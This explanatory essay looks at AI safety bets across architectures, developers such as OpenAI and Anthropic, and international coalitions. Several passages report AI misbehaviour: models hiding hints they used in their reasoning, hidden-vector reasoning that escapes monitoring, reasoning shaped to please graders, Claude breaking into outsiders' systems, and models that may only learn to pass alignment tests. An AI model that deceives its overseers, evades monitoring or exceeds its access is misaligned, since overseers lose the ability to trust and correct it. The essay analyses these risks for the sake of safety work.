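| Rival | What it changes | Displacement | Absorption |
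|---|---|---|---|
| State-space models | How information travels through a long text | Leading models have no attention layers | A few attention layers remain among cheaper ones |
| Diffusion language models | The order in which a model writes | Leading models draft and revise whole passages at once | Models still write from left to right, but a block at a time |
| Reasoning in hidden vectors | The form of the intermediate steps | Leading models stop writing out their reasoning | Some hidden steps take place between written ones |
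| World models | What a model learns to predict | Leading systems learn mainly from video and action | A language model uses a world model for physical tasks |

State-space models bring back recurrence in a form that suits GPUs. The update is linear:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

After two words, h₂ = A²h₀ + ABx₁ + Bx₂. Because the terms add up, a chip can work on separate stretches of text at once and combine the results. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, from December 2023, kept this advantage while letting A and B depend on the input, so the network can keep some words and discard others. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. But the summary has a fixed size, so these models are worse at recalling exact details from much earlier in the text.

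Developers have responded with hybrids. In late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear both used full attention in only one of every four layers, and Moonshot reported that its model needed up to 75% less memory for long texts. MiniMax, another Chinese company, tried a hybrid but returned to full attention for its M2 model because the hybrid had weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. So far, developers have only partly absorbed the alternatives to full attention into their models.

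Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks and fill in many positions in each pass. A model that writes one word at a time needs about 1,000 passes for 1,000 words, while one that fills ten positions per pass needs 100. Kuleshov (2026), in *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model*, covers methods for correcting earlier errors and for *block diffusion*, which produces text of flexible length in chunks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips optimised for transformers could shut out text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. That danger seems modest because most diffusion language models contain a transformer and rely on the same matrix multiplications, although they lose some of the shortcuts that reduce the computation needed for left-to-right writing. If diffusion models became dominant, the way models generate text would change more than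 the underlying network.

Models that reason in hidden vectors don't turn each intermediate thought into a word. In Coconut, which researchers at Meta described in December 2024, the network's last internal state becomes its next input. Each step can then carry more information, because one choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits, whereas an internal state may consist of thousands of numbers. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed the chief executive of Pathway, a company that wants to combine such hidden reasoning with learning from experience and presents this as a move beyond transformers. Coconut shows that a developer could keep the transformer and still stop it from reasoning in words.

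World models differ most from the current approach because they change what the system learns from. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more by watching the world than a chatbot does from all the text online. LeCun usually supports this by calculating that a four-year-old, awake for about 16,000 hours, has taken in more than 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes at roughly two megabytes a second, which is more than the text used to train a large model. But successive moments look nearly the same, so the comparison overstates how much new information a child receives.

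His method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), doesn't try to predict the next video frame in full. In Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report of a talk in September 2026, he rejects predicting pixels as the wrong goal. A JEPA instead predicts a compressed description of what comes next:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the present scene, a is an action, y is the later scene, E is the network that compresses a scene, and P is the predictor. The system can use P to compare possible actions by their predicted results. The error would be zero if E gave every scene the same description, so training needs an additional rule to keep the descriptions different.

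The evidence for world models is mixed. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero report that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The ratio is impressive, but the comparison suits LeCun's argument and doesn't show that the small model could write software. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) cites preprints from LeCun's own circle in which current world models proved brittle. In NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), LeCun and colleagues at New York University describe a partial remedy, a world model that adjusts while planning when, for example, an object turns out lighter than expected.

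World model companies have little commercial record yet. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes an AMI Labs vice-president as saying in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". Fei-Fei Li's World Labs released Atlas to developers in November. Some researchers have switched from language models to world models, including Louis Castricato, who felt he was reaching a dead end after more than seven years on language models, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

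It may be hard to tell when world models have won. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. The same article describes a language model trained on directions for New York taxis, which gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour. If a later language model learns to handle detours, its developers could fairly say that it contains a world model. The other three rivals seem most likely to be absorbed into the current approach. World models are the best candidate to displace it, though this would more plausibly happen first in robotics than in programming or mathematics.

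### Agent foundations

The choice of technical approach affects which safety methods researchers can conceive of. AAAI notes that five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with English sentences, which developers now do routinely. Safety researchers who began before language models had to plan without that option.

Agent foundations is the main example. In the early 2010s, researchers at MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, set out to understand ideal reasoning and decision-making mathematically. They asked how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to check, how it can reason about a world that contains itself, and whether one could design an agent that doesn't resist correction. The programme assumes that powerful AI systems of any kind will resemble such agents closely enough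 for the theory to apply, and that engineers will be able to use the results.

Deep learning weakened the second assumption more than the first. A language model's beliefs and goals, if those words apply at all, emerge from training instead of being written down, so a theorem about which goals would be safe doesn't tell an engineer how to produce them. The programme's surviving contributions are mostly conceptual. Researchers still use its account of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, when they test language models, and its mathematical results on logical uncertainty don't depend on any neural network.

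Defenders reply that this was always the purpose. In its agenda, MIRI compared its work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess. No machine could run the procedure, but it clarified the problem. The comparison is somewhat generous, because chess already had exact rules and a definition of winning. MIRI's leaders wrote in 2020 that a newer line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed, and in 2024 the institute made policy and public communication its priority. Agent foundations research is nearly independent of which approach wins, but it is still a risky bet because the theory may not be ready in time.

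### Interpretability and readable reasoning

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. Many of their current tools are designed for transformers. Some trace which words an attention layer connects, for instance, and others follow information along the channel that links a transformer's layers. If developers stopped using attention, those tools would not work on the new models.

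Interpretability research has already moved from one architecture to another. Chris Olah and colleagues developed many of its basic ideas on convolutional networks for images, where they found groups of artificial neurons that detect curves. When language models became more important, they had to build new tools for attention, but they kept looking for meaningful features and the circuits that connect them. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tested more directly whether methods carry over by applying three designed for transformers to recurrent models, including Mamba. Most of the methods worked, including one that steers a model's output by altering its internal state. They improved some of the methods by using the recurrent models' compressed summary of earlier text.

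This supports the defenders' claim that they study neural networks in general. It is less reassuring about world models. An analyst can often label a feature in a language model by reading the texts that activate it, but a world model's compressed description of a moving scene has no accompanying text to read. Adapting the tools could also take a year or two, which matters if the new approach advances quickly.

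Safety research that relies on readable reasoning depends on much narrower assumptions. Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which people or other programs can check for signs of trouble. This assumes that models keep reasoning in ordinary language and that what they write reflects what determines their answers. The second assumption is already doubtful. In a 2025 Anthropic test, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints that researchers had slipped into questions, it mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

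A switch to hidden vectors would make the first assumption false even if every leading model were still a transformer. Checks on a system's final actions would still work, as would limits on what it can do without permission. Interpretability would become more important because it would be the only way left to see the intermediate steps. Diffusion models would be a middle case, since people can read their drafts but the drafts don't form a step-by-step argument.

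Defenders of this bet acknowledge its weakness. In July 2025, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. They argue that developers can keep a design partly because its reasoning is readable. They are trying to influence which approach wins rather than predict it. Developers can easily keep reasoning readable while hidden reasoning offers little advantage. If one company finds that hidden reasoning makes models much better, its competitors will have to decide how much readability is worth to them.

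### Brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, expects the systems that eventually surpass humans to work more like the brain, learning continually from experience and planning with a model of the world. He disagrees with most of his colleagues, who expect those systems to be language models.

In a 2022 series of essays, Byrnes proposes that most of the brain starts out knowing almost nothing and learns within a lifetime, while a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that make some things feel good and others bad. An engineer who copied only the learning part would have to supply a reward function in place of the innate part. Byrnes studies how human brains produce social instincts such as sympathy, hoping to find a reward function that would make an AI system care about people.

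If language models reach human-level AI first, much of the neuroscience will have no direct use. But the problem of writing a reward that doesn't produce unintended behaviour will remain, and it has become more relevant to language models as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Byrnes would object to overstating this relevance, since he thinks language models get most of their abilities, and much of their humanlike behaviour, from imitating human text.

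Byrnes answers the criticism that he is focusing on an unlikely approach by arguing that thousands of people already work on language models, so one more adds little, while hardly anyone is preparing for the alternative. He also argued in 2025 that a brain-like approach might go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing humans very quickly and with relatively little computing power. If so, safety researchers who waited for proof would start too late. The history of neural networks gives this some support, because AI researchers ignored them for decades and then came around within a few years. But getting from there to today's systems took more than another decade and enormous amounts of computing power, and Byrnes's timetable requires the next change to be much faster.

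LeCun's programme gives Byrnes's work a use even if the details of the brain turn out not to matter. In 2022 LeCun proposed an AI system that would plan with a world model to minimise a cost function, part of which its designers would fix in advance. Byrnes replied in 2023 that LeCun had not explained how to write that function so that the system would treat people well. The same objection would apply to any company that built a working version.

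## Safety bets on a single developer: OpenAI and Anthropic

A researcher who bets on a technical approach only needs it to win, but a funder who bets on a company for the sake of safety also needs the company to keep its safety commitments and give up some of its lead when caution requires it. The best-known bets of this kind were on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both became leading developers, but it is much less clear how they will behave in that position.

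### Two chances multiplied

The chance that such a bet succeeds is

P(leads and behaves well) = P(leads) × P(behaves well, given that it leads)

If a funder backs a company that has a 40% chance of leading and a 50% chance of behaving well once it leads, the bet has a 20% chance of success. There is a 60% chance that another company leads, and a 20% chance that the funder has helped a company that leads and behaves badly, which may be worse than having done nothing. Even 40% is high, since Metaculus forecasters gave no company more than a 35% chance of building AGI first.

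Funders can try to raise the company's chance of leading or its chance of behaving well. In this example, raising the chance of good behaviour from 50% to 60% raises the chance of both from 20% to 24%. Helping the company win increases the chance of a well-behaved leader by less than it increases that combined chance, because its rivals might behave well too. If they would do so 40% of the time, shifting ten percentage points of the chance of leading from them to the company makes a well-behaved leader only one percentage point more likely, because 0.10 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.01.

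### OpenAI and the $30 million board seat

OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI development almost certainly couldn't be stopped, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.) Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

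In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money.

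Open Philanthropy's case for the grant didn't depend on OpenAI coming first. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best combined leading research, top talent and an explicit aim of building transformative AI, and that Vicarious might also qualify. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important. It also considered plans for ten or more years ahead so unreliable that it preferred a close relationship with a leading developer to funding any particular line of research.

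Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", although it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely and expected that there might be more disagreements. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people assessing OpenAI therefore knew it unusually well but were not independent of it.

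Open Philanthropy was right about which developers would matter. Vicarious never became a leading developer, but OpenAI and Google are among the leaders today. It is harder to say whether the board seat improved OpenAI's behaviour. An anonymous comment on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* credits Karnofsky with encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but warns that any one director's effect is hard to establish.

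Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis and several colleagues had left OpenAI to start Anthropic. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board, including Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. The board had formal control of the company but couldn't run it against the wishes of its staff and main investor.

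The grant also had a drawback that didn't depend on how OpenAI turned out. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, yet OpenAI hardly needed the money. Hoffman concluded that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement as a safety project. Open Philanthropy could stop funding OpenAI after three years, but it couldn't easily withdraw that endorsement.

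### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its April 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If OpenAI kept this promise, its supporters wouldn't need it to win, as long as the eventual leader was safe and OpenAI recognised this and gave way. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to building AGI. The same Charter said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough.

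The promise works best if one project is clearly ahead. Suppose that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. All three would meet the typical condition, but it wouldn't be obvious which should stop and which should be helped. The race has mostly been this close since 2023.

OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the promise. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) found that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019, and the promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the promise and a cap on investors' returns as reasons to trust the company's structure. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

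OpenAI's new principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), don't mention stepping aside. They say OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That is a reasonable guess about OpenAI's intentions, although the older promise still stands. A joint pause would suit a close race better than a promise to help a single leader, but the new wording only states an expectation and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything specific.

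OpenAI changed other early commitments as its business grew. Its agreement with Microsoft once said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison recounts that the companies at one point defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, later gave an expert panel the job of verifying it, and in April 2026 effectively abandoned the clause. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, dates the removal to the 2024 version, which cut the statement from several sentences to one.

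A change in wording doesn't prove that behaviour got worse. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, and Altman said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. By late September both companies had reported slowing some training to improve safety. Someone who backed Anthropic as the more careful company would probably have expected it to pause first.

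### Anthropic's calculated bet

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, commercialisation and Altman's leadership, according to Fortune (2026). Their argument for starting another company was close to Altman's in 2015. The commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave that position to developers who care less about safety.

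Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that "a major reason Anthropic exists" is the need to do safety research on the most advanced systems. It gives three reasons for this need. Some dangers may appear only in models nearly as capable as people. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

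This argument requires Anthropic to be near the front, but not in first place. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In 2023 it said it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between its model and the public state of the art had narrowed. Critics say early investors and employees got the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. But in early 2024, Claude 3 Opus took first place on Epoch's index.

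Anthropic's standard for success seems to have risen since then. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws. Calvin objects to, among other things, a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled this better. If the comment reflects Anthropic's strategy, the bet has become much harder to win, because staying first is far harder than staying in the leading group.

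The bet also assumed that Anthropic could sell frontier products while remaining more cautious than its rivals. The company acknowledged in 2023 that its safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. As checks on itself, it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models and their safety.

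Anthropic made that first commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy later in 2023, but weakened it in February 2026. The law firm Cravath (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying certain potentially dangerous work if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. There is a case for it, because the world may be no safer if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue.

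The change also ties Anthropic's behaviour to the size of its lead. Suppose it would delay dangerous work 70% of the time with a year's lead, but 30% of the time with a month's. Most leads since 2023 have lasted a few months, so the lower figure would usually be closer. Anyone estimating the second probability therefore has to consider how Anthropic would behave with a narrow lead, and there is less reason for optimism in that case.

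### Who controls Anthropic after the share sale

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and, as the Associated Press reported, completed the sale in November. It had designed its shares to limit what outside investors can make it do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US financial regulator before the sale, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
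|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds a single share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |

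The Trust is meant to keep the company balancing profit against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The founders control general votes, including the election of the remaining directors. Even if every public shareholder voted for a less cautious strategy, they would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%.

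The founders depend less on the Trust than the table suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Trustees who wanted to stop a dangerous project would therefore need considerable support inside the company, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. The arrangement also depends heavily on the character of the seven founders. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders lose their special vote after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining.

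The company has to pay its bills whatever its voting rules are. According to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), the filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. That is about six years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The company must keep growing quickly to pay for these leases, and a long pause would make that difficult even if every shareholder agreed to it. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

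### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic kept its promise of independent evaluation, and the results are the best public evidence about its behaviour. In an August 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing goals that people didn't intend. METR published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

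Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they suspected that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

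This finding gives little support to the bet on Anthropic, because a company with a decisive lead could no longer rely on weak models for safety. Anthropic's handling of the review does count in its favour, since it had the right to block publication or remove any passage and did neither. The review was fairly light, though, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and so couldn't check much of it for themselves.

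Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. From 15 October, six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

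Competition still limited what METR could publish. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That reason is sensible, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement about the most important evidence.

METR had also found in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version in response (METR, 2026). Anthropic therefore seems willing to correct weak arguments, though twice in one year an outsider had to point them out.

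Anthropic's own disclosures are mixed too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several lapses described in the August report. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. In another, training exposed the models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to write what its graders want to see. Disclosing these lapses suggests honesty, but a very careful company would have had fewer of them. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic also said that incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals.

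Even an honest and careful company would find it hard to prove that it will behave well. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. The 50% in the worked example is therefore only a guess, and METR's reviews don't provide a better estimate.

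### Which company should a safety researcher join?

People also bet on developers with their careers. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, has recommended some safety jobs at leading developers while warning that work there can also do harm. In 2024 critics urged it to remove OpenAI from its job board, but it kept listing safety and security roles there. Some critics now advise people considering Anthropic to treat it as an ordinary frontier developer rather than a safety organisation.

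OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how such a choice can go wrong. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to new products. Anyone who joined because they correctly expected OpenAI to remain a leading developer still misjudged what the company would do for safety.

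Researchers can change employers more easily than funders can redirect a grant. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued similar work there. But researchers who move leave behind colleagues, private code and whatever influence they had built up. Owning shares in their employer may also make it harder for them to criticise the company or leave it.

Under the two-factor calculation, the value of joining a company depends on how much one person could change its behaviour as well as on its chance of winning. A researcher who makes good behaviour one percentage point more likely at a company with a 40% chance of leading raises the overall chance that the leading company behaves well by 0.4 points. At a company with a 10% chance, she would have to make four times as much difference to achieve the same. A less likely winner can therefore be the better choice if it has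 few safety staff and would listen to her, but she would need much more influence there to make up for its lower odds.

She should also consider whether her work will help the company win. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings to make models more helpful, and it also makes them more valuable. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people in AI safety therefore argue over whether it "really" was safety research, though Anthropic believes it was. Someone who thinks her employer is no safer than its rivals would have less reason to welcome the commercial benefit.

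METR's staff inside Anthropic show another way to get access to the most advanced models. Their jobs don't depend on Anthropic's success, and their methods would be useful at any other developer that let them in. But unlike Anthropic's own researchers and managers, they can't decide what the company builds.

### Speeding up the race or changing its rules

Critics argue that bets on a safer developer create more competitors. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be the only leading developer. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Two of today's three leading developers therefore began as attempts to do better than an existing one. Nobody can know how fast AI would have advanced without them, but three companies racing one another very likely moved faster than Google would have alone.

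The second criticism is that commercial pressure changes the company that people bet on. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Musk both reacted favourably, but Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company won't slow down on its own. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and argues that the present race for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

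Defenders reply that a careful company can make its rivals more careful even if it doesn't win the race. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be cautious and still succeed, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Anthropic hopes its published safety goals will likewise inspire other developers to publish their own.

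Anthropic can also point to its influence on law. It supported SB 53, California's law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans, at a time when, according to Amodei, AI regulation was very unpopular. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues more broadly that the size of the risk isn't fixed, because it depends on choices made by developers and governments. Safeguards that spread to every developer apply no matter which one dominates.

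This is the best argument for having backed Anthropic, because most of the benefit would survive if another company took the lead. But influence can also weaken the rules. Rivals can copy Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to unilaterally delay dangerous work as easily as they copied the original policy. Calvin's list also includes a draft bill, shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and, in his view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

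Defenders also can't completely separate influence from leading. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company practising them is at the frontier. If so, Anthropic has to keep building more capable models to keep its influence, which critics say speeds up the race. The bet is easiest to defend if a place in the leading group is enough, as Anthropic's research argument implied in 2023. Once the company believes it has to be first, almost any delay can look like a threat to its safety mission as well as its business.

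## Safety bets on a coalition of countries or companies

Some safety plans back a coalition of countries or companies because a coalition leads whenever any of its members does. A bet on American developers as a group, for example, succeeds whether Anthropic or Google comes first. A coalition's success is therefore easier to predict than a single company's, but its members can leave, quarrel or break their agreements.

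Four proposals have had the most influence, and each makes a different assumption about who will lead:

| Proposal | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A lead held by democracies | Democracies stay clearly ahead, and their governments and developers cooperate |
| Mutual deterrence between states | No state gets so far ahead that rivals can't stop it, and rivals notice in time |
| One joint international project | The leading developers join, or the members can catch up without them |
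| Voluntary pacts among companies | The eventual leader signs, or behaves as if it had |

### A lead held by democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making machines. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its adversaries would eventually do better by accepting this offer than by competing.

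Amodei thought a temporary advantage might be enough because AI can help make smarter AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). In his follow-up, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still opposed selling advanced chips to China but also wanted firm limits on how democracies use AI against their own citizens. A bet on the entente therefore depends on how its members behave as well as on their lead, just as a bet on a single company does.

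In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". He argues that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so the side that builds it first may be the first to lose control of it. He would rather each country set binding safety standards for its own developers, which the United States and China both have selfish reasons to do. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of which country will lead would be of little use. Supporters of the entente can reply that a lead gives its holder time to be careful, but a coalition five months ahead can pause for only about five months before it loses first place.

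The Chinese government rejects such a coalition. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published a year before Amodei's essay, opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. These are official positions and may not show what China would accept in a negotiation. Still, they give little reason to expect China to stop competing in return for a share of the benefits.

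### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They predict that rivals will sabotage any state close to dominance by tampering with its training runs, launching cyberattacks or, in the extreme, striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and want states to stabilise it with clear warnings and ways to verify what others are doing.

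For this to work, rivals only have to recognise a dangerous project while they can still disrupt it, not predict who will win. They should mainly watch for AI that does AI research without any human help, which could put one state far ahead of the others.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so neither is likely to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. David Abecassis objects that this might happen within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time needed at months to years.

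The two replies are compatible only if automated research is fast enough for a state to pull decisively ahead of a rival a few months behind, but slow enough for that rival to notice and act. Current evidence can't establish whether its speed will fall within that range. Epoch's test of AI research skills, for instance, didn't measure how fast research would go once models could do all of it.

Rivals also must be able to see what a developer is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, partly because security at most AI companies is very lax. Better security would keep models away from criminals, but it would also make secret projects harder to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and they want inspections and other verification to replace spying over time.

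Critics at RAND, a research organisation, add that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but think any race to superintelligence would create it. That is a reasonable reply to someone who expects such a race anyway, but a much weaker reply to Tegmark, who wants to prevent one.

### One joint project

In November 2025, the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several European research groups. Under the proposal, states would pool computing infrastructure, data and talent to depend less on the few companies that now dominate AI. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter arrangement, in which one international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would have the exclusive right to develop the most advanced systems.

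A project without the United States or China would start far behind. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, a quarter of the American share, and American cloud companies own some of it. Even if every other country joined, the project would have to use its chips much better than American developers do, or accept a place behind them.

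If both countries joined, nobody would need to predict which would lead, but each would have to give up the advantage it is now trying to gain. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose plans for a single project, including a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory, because they see such plans as bids for a monopoly. This objection is more convincing against a project that leaves out a superpower than against one that includes every superpower.

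### Is a national lead easier to predict?

Since March 2023 the capability lead on Epoch's index has changed companies eleven times, but a US company has always held it. The rule used earlier for the transformer's dominance gives a country that has led for 45 months an 82% chance of leading for the next year and a 54% chance of leading for the next four years. Even a company that lost first place as slowly as OpenAI has would have only a 13% chance of keeping it for a year.

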